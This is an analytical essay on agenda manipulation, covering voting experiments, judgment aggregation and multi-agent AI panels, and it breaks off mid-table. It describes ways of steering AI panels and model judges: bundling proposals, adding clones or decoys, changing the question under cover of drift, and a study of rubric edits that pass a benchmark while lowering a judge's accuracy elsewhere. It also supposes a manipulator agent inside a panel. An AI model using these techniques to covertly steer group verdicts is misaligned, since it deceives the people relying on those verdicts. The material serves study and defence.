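In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Plott tested what happens when nobody controls the agenda. Committees of five chose a point on a blackboard grid, and each member's payment depended on the point chosen. The starting point paid everyone badly. Any member could propose moving to a new point or stopping, and a majority decided.

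When the grid had an unbeaten point, committees tended to finish near it. In one series of ten committees, three chose it exactly, and the average result was (60, 72), compared with an unbeaten point of (61, 69). In another series, seven of 40 chose it exactly. The unbeaten point predicted the results better than any of the 15 rival theories Fiorina and Plott tested. They then moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that every point on the grid lost to some other. By McKelvey's theorem, a chain of majority votes could now lead almost anywhere, but the committees' choices were still close together, much as before.

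This is good evidence that the lack of a Condorcet winner doesn't by itself make a group wander among possible outcomes. It is weaker evidence of how a group would fare against a determined chair, because these committees didn't have one. The rule for when to stop still mattered a lot. Other researchers had ended their experiments as soon as one proposal beat five alternatives. If Fiorina and Plott had used that rule, and members had behaved the same way, 17 of the 40 results in that longer series would have been different.

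Later experiments added an agenda-setter. In one that Palfrey describes, Kormendi and Plott let one of the five members block any proposal. Results fell close to the line between the old unbeaten point and that member's ideal point. Eavey and Miller let a setter make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the setters got better results than they would have under an open agenda. But they offered the other members more than they needed to, and so got less than the theory predicts. Palfrey compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Proposers in that game also tend to offer more than they need to.

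### Do people learn to look ahead?

Voters in the flying-club experiments could hardly look ahead, because they didn't know one another's preferences. By contrast, in an experiment Palfrey describes, Herzberg and Wilson put one person on a committee with four computerised voters, told the person how the computers ranked the options, and said that the computers would always vote sincerely. Whether the agenda had four, six or eight options, the committee reached the sincere-voting result more often than the strategic-voting result, even though subjects had practised about five times on average. Telling subjects that the computers voted sincerely may have encouraged them to do the same, so the experiment could understate people's ability to vote strategically.

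Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, made the task easier by using agendas with only two stages, and they had each group meet ten times. Sessions varied in whether members knew how many voters held each set of preferences, and in whether those preferences changed at every meeting or stayed the same until the group reached the strategic result. People voted sincerely at first and more strategically with experience. Keeping preferences the same between meetings encouraged strategic voting more than telling members how preferences were distributed. People seem to have learned more from watching a vote go wrong than from working out the result beforehand.

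A chair may therefore have the most power over a group that meets only once, as the flying club did. Most AI panels are in the same position, because they start afresh for each question unless a developer gives them a memory of earlier votes.

Theorists have usually found that strategic voters reduce the chair's power, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that these theorists usually considered only amendment agendas. Congress and other bodies use many other kinds, and when these are included, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

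In some settings, though, control of the order hardly matters. *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control. Theory and Experiments* examines committees whose members each have a bonus vote to cast on one of several proposals. The chair picks the order and could in theory use that choice to signal which proposals she cares about. Subjects mostly ignored such subtleties and cast the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most, and payoffs were practically the same as when the chair didn't control the order. Committees using this kind of voting decide each proposal separately, so putting one first doesn't eliminate another.

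### Are majority cycles common?

William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that cycles are common on important political questions, partly because losing politicians have a reason to create them by raising new issues. One of his examples is a 1956 US House bill to help pay for school buildings. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House passed the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker thought a majority would have preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete a cycle.

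The House never took that third vote. Opponents of school aid also had a reason to support the amendment just to sink the bill, so the votes it did take may not show what members wanted. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie raised this kind of objection to Riker's cases and other published examples. Mackie concluded that almost none of them is convincing, because the supposed cycle depends on guesses about preferences that the historical record doesn't support.

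Mackie seems to be right about how often cycles have been shown to occur. It is harder to tell how often they actually occur, because legislatures rarely vote on every pair of options, and a clever agenda-setter would try to prevent a vote on the pair that would reveal the cycle.

If three voters rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. With four options, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises to one in nine. These figures are only a rough guide, because real voters don't rank options at random, and similarities among their rankings usually make cycles rarer.

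The best-known such pattern is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, someone whose ideal tax rate is 30% will normally prefer 35% to 40%. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. With three options, the middle one cannot be anyone's last choice. In the three-agent health example, each design is some agent's last choice, so no arrangement of the designs makes all three agents' preferences single-peaked.

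A group doesn't need to agree on the best option to have single-peaked preferences, only on what the disagreement is about. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect. They used Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers questions, reads briefing material, discusses the issue and answers again. For each group, they found the line that fitted the most people and measured what share it fitted. (In the health example, the best line fits two agents out of three.)

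The share rose after discussion, more so on issues the public had thought about less and among people who seemed to have got more out of the discussion. Participants did not generally come to agree more on the answer, so growing consensus can't explain the change.

Discussion may therefore protect a group against someone who controls the order of votes. It also creates an opportunity for anyone who can influence which line the group adopts. Members who come to see health coverage mainly as a question of cost may put a different option in the middle than members who see it as a question of choice. It is unclear whether discussion among language models has a similar effect.

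### How consistent are model judges?

A single language model can also produce a cycle when it compares answers in pairs. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares pairs of answers from other models. They counted how often the judge's verdicts were inconsistent across three models' answers to the same instruction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives similar figures for newer judges comparing long answers.

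| Judge | Share of inconsistent verdicts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when the three models were about equally good. This matters for a panel because a chair would most want to interfere in close decisions.

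Part of the problem is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, swapping the answers changed at least one verdict for over 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent verdicts by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even where swapping the answers never changed its preference, so position bias was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

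*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a stricter test. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices came from one fixed ranking plus random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models tested broke this rule on all the datasets, and neither noise nor prompt wording explained the violations. A model can break the rule without having cyclic preferences, since one that picks A over C only 60% of the time still prefers A. The result suggests that one model can behave a bit like a committee, with several rankings inside it.

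These inconsistencies give some power to whoever chooses the comparisons. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models kept their place from one ranking to another. The person who picks the baseline could therefore raise a favoured model's rank without changing any answers.

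When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions and both orders, they found no outright cycles among the 20 models. But a panel that has to settle one question can't average over hundreds of others.

### Do language models vote strategically?

The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues has baselines but no model results yet. In its 300 elections where a false ballot could help, a voter who fills in a ballot at random gets a better result 22% of the time. The figure is 13% under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, and 30% under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option in each round. A model has to beat these figures before anyone can credit it with strategy. Even a high score would not show that a model can look ahead through a series of votes without knowing how the others will vote, which is harder than filling in one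 ballot with all the others in view.

Studies of other kinds of decision suggest that the answer will vary between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put two Llama models through a bidding procedure designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. The winning bid matched the bidder's true value in all 30 trials with one model and in one of 30 with the other. The second model bid between 75 and 100 when the true value was 90. Because some of these bids were too high, they look more like mistakes than strategy. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted and a procedure matched them. Agents mostly told the truth when lying could not help. Under one procedure that rewards lying, some of them lied successfully, but under a more complicated one their lies often backfired.

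*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) is the closest thing to an agenda experiment. One model played three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One representative chose the only plan to go to a vote, and if it failed, everyone got a fallback payoff. With GPT-4.1 in all three roles and conflicting interests, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule. All 15 left a group worse off than the fallback, although a plan that would have helped all three was always available.

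The models playing agenda-setter were not especially good at it. When Ali replayed the GPT-4.1 games and told the setter how many groups would gain from each plan and how many votes it needed, it chose its best winnable plan 32 percentage points more often. In later games with a Qwen model, all three representatives had to agree. In one of these games, the fallback gave each group about 42 points, and the setter proposed a plan that gave its own group 77 and another group 33. The representative of the group offered 33 voted no, and the setter ended up with 41. A plan that helped everyone could have given it 57.

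The Qwen voters were more reliable. In the final experiment they approved all 37 plans that helped every group, and the representative who stood to lose rejected all 83 of the others. But each game had only one vote, so sincere and strategic voting were the same, and the result can't show whether these models would look ahead to later votes in a longer agenda.

### Cycles in a panel of similar models

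Five copies of one model with the same instructions will probably rank the options in much the same way, and a group whose members agree has no majority cycle to exploit. Even three agents with random rankings would produce a cycle over three options only one time in 18, so cycles should be fairly rare in an ordinary panel.

Developers can make cycles more likely by giving the agents different jobs. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters that rank AI models, and finds that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency are combined. A panel with one agent judging cost, one judging quality and one judging speed is a similar arrangement. However, the paper's method finds cycles readily, because it counts a subject as cyclic if at least one set of three measures produces a cycle.

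Long lists of options are another risk. A list of ten answers contains 120 sets of three, so a model that judged 5% of them inconsistently would produce about six cycles. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) finds that model judges often produce cycles when they compare many answers, and that having them check each criterion separately reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Many of these cycles may be harmless, because they involve only weak answers and leave one answer that beats all the rest. A majority vote among several agents would cancel out some of the inconsistency, but less of it if the agents are copies that make the same mistakes.

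Even without cycles, order can matter if a coordinator asks the agents to accept or reject answers one at a time. Suppose three agents each write a draft and rank their own first, which is plausible because researchers have repeatedly found that model judges favour their own output. All three rank a fourth draft second, so it beats each of the others by two votes to one. If the coordinator starts with the fourth draft, all three agents, voting sincerely, reject it because each prefers its own draft, which hasn't been put to a vote yet.

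## How can changing the question or the list of options change the verdict?

An agenda-setter who can't choose the order of votes may still be able to choose what the group votes on. That choice can reverse a verdict even if there is no majority cycle and everyone answers sincerely.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Suppose three AI agents review a proposed change to a company's software. They should approve it only if it is both safe and needed, and they judge it as follows:

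| Agent | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on whether to approve the change, it rejects it by two to one. If it votes separately on whether the change is safe and whether it is needed, it says yes to both by two to one, and a program that combines those answers will approve the change. Each agent is consistent, and none has changed its mind. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox when it happens in a court. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes the same pattern with three judges in a contract case. One majority finds that there was a contract and another finds that the defendant broke it, but only one judge would hold the defendant liable.

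When approval needs a yes on every point, voting on each point separately can only help the side that wants approval. If a change must be both safe and needed, everyone in a majority that would approve it in a single vote thinks it is both, so each point also passes separately. When one reason is enough to act, splitting the question helps the side that opposes acting. Suppose a panel must halt a release if it has a security flaw or a legal problem. One agent sees only a security flaw, another sees only a legal problem, and the third sees neither. A single vote on halting passes two to one, but separate votes on the two reasons both fail, so the release goes ahead.

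The gap can get wider when there are more points to vote on. Suppose the software example had a third requirement, that the change is affordable, and each agent voted no on a different one of the three. Every requirement would pass by two to one, although all three agents would think the panel should reject the change.

The dilemma isn't especially rare. If three agents answered the two original questions by tossing coins, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers would produce it, or about 9%. Like majority cycles, it is probably rarer among copies of one model than among agents with different jobs.

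Voting on the reasons gives the group a verdict it can justify, while voting on the conclusion gives it one that most members accept, so neither method is simply the correct one. According to *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, much of the legal literature on the dilemma is about when judges should use each method. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager suggested that a court hold a "metavote" on the method, after discussing questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. A metavote works best before the members have made up their minds. Once the three agents above know one another's views, agents 2 and 3 can get the change rejected by choosing to vote on the conclusion, so the metavote becomes a vote on the change itself.

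### Arizona v. Fulminante

The US Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in Arizona v. Fulminante (1991). Oreste Fulminante had told a fellow prisoner, who was a paid FBI informant, that he had murdered his stepdaughter. The informant had offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth. The jury heard the confession and convicted him, but Arizona's Supreme Court ordered a new trial without the confession.

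The justices had to answer three questions. Had the informant coerced the confession? If so, could a court ever excuse the use of a coerced confession as "harmless error", meaning a mistake that made no difference to the verdict? And was the mistake harmless in this case? The opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, give these answers:

| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Was this one harmless? | New trial, going by their own answers? |
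|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |
| Majority | Yes (5 to 4) | Yes (5 to 4) | No (5 to 3) | No (5 to 4) |

The Court's answers to the three questions required a new trial, yet five of the nine justices held views that would have let the conviction stand. Kennedy decided the outcome by voting for a new trial, although he still thought the confession was voluntary. He accepted the majority's finding of coercion because he wanted to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a capital case. Fulminante got a new trial by five votes to four.

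Kennedy's one vote determined whether the Court would decide by its reasons or by its members' conclusions, and that settled the case. He explained all this in a published opinion, so it would be unfair to call it a trick. In an AI panel, the programmer who writes the code for combining answers usually chooses between reasons and conclusions, perhaps without noticing the choice.

### Choosing which propositions to put

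A chair who knows the members' views can exploit the dilemma. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. The board has three members:

| Member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
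| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The chair takes the question about prices off the agenda. The group answers yes to the other two questions, and those answers together imply that prices will rise. If he had put all three to a vote, the group would have answered no on prices, and somebody would have noticed the contradiction.

Dietrich asks which ways of combining judgments would stop a chair from doing this. He assumes that the group's answers must always be complete and consistent, which rules out simple majority voting for many sets of questions. He then defines three levels of protection:

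| Protection | What a new agenda must not reverse | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The group's answer to any question that is on both agendas | If the rule respects unanimous votes, one fixed member decides everything, for agendas with certain dense logical links |
| Full | Also any answer that follows logically from the group's other answers | With more than one issue on the agenda, either one fixed member decides or the result never depends on the members at all |
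| Focal | Only answers that every member accepts, stated or implied | The group must always adopt the complete set of answers of one of its members, though not always the same one |

Basic protection requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on the members' answers to that question. If it depended on anything else, a chair could change it by adding or removing other questions. On some agendas, this requirement leads to a dictator. Ranking three or more options is one such agenda, and the result there is Arrow's impossibility theorem. The software example, with its two reasons and one conclusion, is not such an agenda.

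Focal protection is the only one of the three that a group could accept. A panel could adopt the answers of whichever agent agrees most often with the majority. In the case where all three agents wanted to reject the change for different reasons, this panel would reject it. However, a chair can still reverse any verdict that even one member disputes. Combining focal with basic protection also makes one member a dictator again, for almost every agenda with more than two issues.

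The exceptions are questions ordered so that anyone who says yes to one must say yes to all the later ones, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most 2% or at most 3%. Majority voting on each question then gives consistent answers, which match the median member's, for much the same reason that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles.

All of these results assume that members' judgments stay the same whatever the chair puts on the agenda. Dietrich points out that a group without this stability would be open to further manipulation, which he doesn't model. Language models often lack this stability, as the experiment with 82 models and two descriptions of one dilemma showed, so an AI panel is probably easier to manipulate than the theorems suggest. Someone could also keep the propositions unchanged and exploit an ambiguous word in one of them, such as "safe", which is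 a known weakness of two-sided AI debate.

### Bundling and splitting

A chair can also leave every proposition on the agenda and change how many the group decides at once. Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013), in *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, imagine a committee that has to approve or deny several shops' applications for lower taxes. Here are five members and three applications:

| Member | Application 1 | Application 2 | Application 3 | All three as a package |
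|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The applications each fail three to two if the committee votes on them separately. But members 3, 4 and 5 each like two of the three applications, so if the chair insists on a single vote, they support the package and all three pass. This is known as the Ostrogorski paradox. If every yes and no in the table were swapped, each application would pass by itself but the package would fail.

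The example assumes that members care equally about every application and support any bundle in which they like at least half the applications. A bundle therefore passes only if at least half the members each like at least half of it. This means a chair can't get everything approved if fewer than a quarter of all the individual judgments are in her favour. In the table, 6 of the 15 judgments are in her favour, which is more than a quarter.

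A chair with many issues to put to a vote can sort them into several bundles. Alon and colleagues prove that finding a set of bundles that gets everything approved is NP-complete, but that the typical case is easy. Suppose each member agrees with the chair on each issue independently, with some fixed probability. If that probability is at least a half and there are enough issues, there is almost always a set of bundles that gives the chair everything she wants, and a fast method finds it. If the probability is below a half, she almost certainly can't win even one issue by bundling, as long as the number of members isn't very small relative to the number of issues.

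The case of exactly a half is striking because issue-by-issue voting would give the chair only about half of what she wants. The method first picks out issues that slightly less than half the members support and groups them in threes. A few of these groups pass because support for their issues happens to overlap roughly as in the table. Everything else goes into one big bundle. With some of the less popular issues gone, average support in that bundle is now a little above a half, which is enough for it to pass.

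These results describe what happens as the numbers of agents and issues grow, so they are at best a rough guide to five agents with six issues. They suggest that bundling is most useful to a chair whose views are about as popular as the opposite ones, which is also when an outsider would find the result least surprising.

Bundling several issues into one proposal isn't suspicious in itself. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, find that it saves time and generally turns out well for the group, although members can no longer say what they think of each issue.

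Some rules for combining judgments let an unrelated question affect the result, even when members answer every question separately. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, use the example of people labelling two photographs, one possibly of Paris and the other possibly of Rome. The two labels are unrelated, so a good rule should give the same labels whether it handles the photographs together or apart. They call this property agenda separability, and six of the seven main rules they examine have it, including one that picks the consistent set of answers with the most total support.

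The exception is a rule that keeps the unhappiest member as happy as possible. Suppose two agents answer yes to each of two unrelated questions and a third answers no to both. If the questions are decided separately, each is a tie under this rule, because either answer leaves somebody with one disagreement. Both pass if ties go to yes. But when the questions are decided together, two yeses would leave the third agent with two disagreements, while one yes and one no would leave everybody with one. The rule then allows only one of the two to pass, so someone who wants to block a proposal has a reason to attach another one to it.

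### Adding a near-copy

An agenda-setter can do similar things with a list of options. Suppose nine agents vote on whether to launch a product now or postpone it, and postponing wins by five to four. Before the vote counts, one agent remarks that "postpone" is vague and asks the panel to list two versions, a delay of one week and a delay of two. The panel votes again, and each agent picks one option:

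| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Postpone by one week | 3 |
| Postpone by two weeks | 2 |
| Launch now | 4 |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so splitting an option usually hurts it. Suppose nine agents are choosing between launching now and delaying, and a request for more detail splits the delay into two options. Launching now can then win even though five of the nine agents prefer either delay. The split is hard to object to because the request was reasonable.

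Under other rules a copy can help. Go back to the two original options and suppose the panel uses the Borda count, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. An agent who wants to launch adds a slightly worse version, launching now without a press release. Everybody ranks it just below a normal launch:

| Agents | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
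|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Postpone | Launch | Launch without press release |
| 4 | Launch | Launch without press release | Postpone |

Launching now gets 13 points and postponing gets 10, but postponing would have won if those had been the only two options. The third option comes last with four points, but four ballots rank it between launching and postponing, which increases launching's lead over postponing on those ballots.

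In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for this weakness, called independence of clones. A set of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule passes if adding or removing a clone never helps or hurts the options outside the set, and never changes whether the winner comes from inside it. Plurality and the Borda count both fail, because adding clones can hurt the set under plurality and help it under Borda. Instant-runoff voting and some other rules pass, so a panel can avoid this weakness by switching to one of them.

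Near-copies may turn up in AI panels without any manipulation. If each agent writes its own draft, as in Kaesberg's experiments, several copies of one model could easily produce almost the same draft and split their votes among the versions, which would give an unusual draft an advantage. Merging drafts that give the same answer could fix this, but whoever decides which drafts are the same would then also be setting the agenda.

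### Irrelevant alternatives

In both nine-agent examples, an option that can't win changes which other option wins. People often call such an option a spoiler. Kenneth Arrow tried to rule out a closely related problem with a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how the members rank those two.

The Borda count violates it. Suppose the three options from the last example stay the same, but the four agents who want to launch decide that launching without a press release is worse than postponing. They still prefer launching to postponing, so no agent has changed its mind about those two. Yet postponing now gets 14 points and beats launching, which still has 13.

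Arrow defended IIA mainly as a protection against agenda manipulation. Vannucci argues that a group may not need it for that purpose, depending on when members give their rankings. If the group first settles the list of options and then asks members to rank only those, a rule that satisfies IIA is protected, and a protected rule must satisfy at least a weaker version of IIA. But IIA combined with even minimal fairness requirements leaves only a rule that declares every option equally good, whatever the members think. If the group must also respect unanimous rankings, no rule meets all the requirements, which is Arrow's impossibility result.

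Now suppose members rank every option that could be on the list while also proposing what should be on it. The group combines these rankings into one, then crosses out whatever isn't on the final list. The remaining options stay in the same order whichever list the group chooses, so nobody can change that order by adding a spoiler. Vannucci proves that this holds for any rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, whether or not the rule satisfies IIA. In the launch example, the panel would use the Borda count to rank all three options even if the launch without a press release wasn't on the final list, so launching would come out ahead either way.

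People rarely work like this because ranking dozens of options that may never come up is tedious. A panel of language models can do it easily, so the method may be more useful for AI than it ever was for committees. It has two gaps. First, someone has to decide which options are possible, and Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure does that. In the launch example, the manipulator only needs to get the extra version admitted at that stage. Second, crossing out the group's favourite still works.

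### Decoys

An extra option can also change the members' own rankings, which have stayed fixed so far. Suppose a panel is choosing between two software suppliers, one cheaper and the other more reliable. Someone adds a third that is as reliable as the second but costs more. No sensible buyer would pick it, but it makes the second supplier look like good value. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this decoy effect in people in 1982, and marketers have used it ever since.

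Itay Itzhak and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models show the decoy effect too, and that the biases they tested were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Those models are old by now, and each one answered alone. It isn't clear whether discussion in a panel would expose a decoy or give the panel more reasons to prefer the supplier it was meant to favor.

A voting rule that resists clones doesn't protect against a decoy, because the decoy changes the ballots themselves. Asking members to rank every possible option in advance doesn't help either if the decoy is among them. Asking fresh copies of the agents to choose from the list without the weak option might help, by showing whether they still prefer the same supplier.

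### Panels that lose the question by accident

A panel can also end up answering a different question unintentionally. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied what they call problem drift, in which a panel's answers get worse as the discussion moves away from the task. They gave three agents expert roles suited to each task and had them talk for seven rounds, with a vote on the best answer after each. Three of the ten tasks involved writing (summaries, paraphrases and translations), three tested reasoning, three tested knowledge and one tested whether the agents could follow detailed instructions.

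To measure drift, Becker and colleagues scored the panel's answer after each round and subtracted the previous round's score. A debate drifts if these changes add up to a loss over several rounds. They report drift in 76% to 89% of debates on writing tasks and in 7% to 21% of debates on more objective or complex tasks. Drift on multiple-choice questions is rarer but more damaging, because the panel abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Only 9% of the drifting translation debates returned to their earlier level. Recovery was most common on ethics questions, at 45%.

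The agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases, so most of the discussion took place after they had an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, 4% of answers were better after seven rounds than after one, and almost 9% were worse.

The high figures for writing tasks need some caution. In one debate, the agents had to translate a German sentence about a statement that would be arrogant to make. They had a good version, but one agent suggested improving it for "more formal or written contexts", although the task didn't mention formality. The others agreed, and over the next round "statement" became "assertion" and "arrogant" became "presumptuous". The translation's score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 57 to 0. The new sentence isn't a terrible translation, so some of what Becker and colleagues count as drift is probably just rewording. But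 the agents did replace the task they were given with one that an agent introduced during the debate.

Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates to identify the problems, and could mark more than one in each. They found a lack of progress in 35%, poor feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity in 25%. In 35 of the 170 debates, about a fifth, agents went off topic or ignored the instructions, the category closest to a changed question. Becker and colleagues suspect that the expert roles are part of the cause, because they lead agents to put their own preferences above the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same cause for what it calls goal drift.

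Becker and colleagues also built a model that compares the answers from two successive rounds to detect whether the panel is drifting. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57% of real cases, but only 15% of its alarms were right. Their remedy is a fourth agent that steps in after a bad round and tells the others how to improve the discussion. With weaker agents, it fixed 31% of drift cases, but the experimenters used the correct answers to tell it when to step in. With a stronger model and interventions timed the same way, the number of drifting debates fell from 49 to about 40 out of 373. Rerunning the bad round instead reduced it to about 36.

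Another possible remedy is to remind agents of their task. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model exceeded its word limit after a few rounds of conflicting requests, then obeyed it again as soon as it was reminded of the original rules, though this was only one conversation with one model. The agents in Becker's experiments were shown the task every time they spoke and still drifted, so reminders probably help more when agents have forgotten a rule than when their discussion has led them to reinterpret the question.

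This makes a deliberate change of question hard to recognise. If someone had suggested the formal translation in order to change the question, the transcript would look exactly the same. As an invented example, suppose one panel in 100 contains a manipulator who always gets the question changed, and 5% of honest panels change it by accident. Then only about one changed question in six comes from a manipulator.

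The drift detector wouldn't be much use here even if it were more accurate. It checks whether answers get worse, but a manipulator may be satisfied with an excellent answer to the wrong question. It also compares each answer only with the one before, so it could miss a gradual change. Comparing the final question with the original would catch more of these changes.

A single transcript isn't enough to tell whether an agent changed the question on purpose. A developer could run the same panel many times, with and without the suspected agent. A manipulator's changes should keep favouring the same side, unlike accidental ones. This test isn't conclusive, because an honest agent with a strong professional role, such as a lawyer who turns every question into one about liability, would produce much the same pattern.

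## How can shifting the criteria or the wording change the verdict?

A group can settle its question, its options and their order without settling what counts in an option's favour or how to describe the options. Participants can easily influence both during a discussion, because a remark about what matters most sounds like an ordinary contribution.

### Weights, splits and scales

Suppose a hospital asks a panel of AI agents to choose between two transcription services, X and Y. The agents all give X 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for cost, and Y 6 for accuracy and 7 for cost (a higher cost score means a cheaper service). With equal weights, Y wins by 6.5 to 6. If accuracy counts for 60% and cost for 40%, X wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The winner changes when the weight on accuracy passes about 57%.

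An agent that prefers X can give accuracy more weight without proposing a new weight. It can point out that mistakes in drug names are more dangerous than other mistakes, and suggest scoring the two separately. X gets 9 on both and Y gets 6 on both. If the panel then averages three equally weighted criteria, X wins by 7 to 6.3, because accuracy now makes up two-thirds of the total instead of half. If another agent had also split cost into purchase price and running costs, with the same scores on each, Y would be ahead again.

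The scale can have the same effect. Suppose X costs $70,000 a year and Y costs $30,000, and the cost score falls steadily from 10 for a free service to 0 for one that costs $100,000. Someone suggests setting the zero point at $200,000 instead, because one service on the market costs that much. The gap between their cost scores shrinks from four points to two, and X now wins with equal weights.

| Criteria | X | Y | Winner |
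|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and cost, equal weights | 6.0 | 6.5 | Y |
| Accuracy 60%, cost 40% | 6.6 | 6.4 | X |
| Accuracy split in two, three equal weights | 7.0 | 6.3 | X |
| Equal weights, cost scale runs to $200,000 | 7.75 | 7.25 | X |

Some options can't win just by changing the weights. A third service, Z, scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for cost, and it loses to X or Y under any weights, even though neither beats it on both criteria. But Z wins if the panel requires a cost score of at least 5 and then picks the most accurate service that passes. X scores below 5 on cost, and Z is more accurate than Y.

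A panel that sets weights by averaging its members' proposals is also easy to manipulate. If two agents propose 50% for accuracy and a third proposes 75%, the average is just over 58%, which is enough for X to win. If the panel used the median instead, the weight would stay at 50% and Y would win.

Good rubric design helps only a little. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers use rubrics with language models, lists independent criteria among the properties of a good rubric. The two accuracy criteria are probably not independent, since a service that gets drug names right usually gets other words right too. But independent criteria can still have the wrong weights. The survey also describes "atomic" rubrics, which break quality into many small yes-or-no items. If each item is worth one point, a checklist with eight items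 on accuracy and two on cost gives accuracy 80% of the weight, and whoever writes it may not realize they are choosing weights.

### Criteria that fit the candidate

People shift criteria like this without necessarily meaning to. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate candidates for jobs such as police chief. Some candidates were streetwise and others had more formal education. The evaluators changed their view of what the job required, rather than rating men and women as having different strengths. They thought education mattered more for a police chief when a male candidate had it than when he lacked it. For a job that people associate with women, the shift favoured female candidates.

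The bias disappeared when evaluators committed to their criteria before learning the candidate's gender, which suggests that shifting criteria caused it. Like the evaluators who already knew the candidate's gender, an agent that has already read the options could propose criteria that suit its favourite and give a sensible reason for each one.

### Small edits to a rubric

A person who can edit a rubric may be able to shift a model judge's verdicts without adding or removing a criterion. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how large this shift can be in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. Their judge, Qwen3-14B, used a written rubric to pick the more helpful or less harmful answer from each pair. Accuracy was the share of pairs on which it agreed with human annotators.

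Developers usually check a rubric on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, and then use it on other material. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for edited rubrics that did about as well as the original on the benchmark but worse on a different set of questions. They repeated this for four pairs of question sets:

| Type of judgment and target questions | Benchmark accuracy, original and edited | Target accuracy, original and edited |
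|---|---|---|
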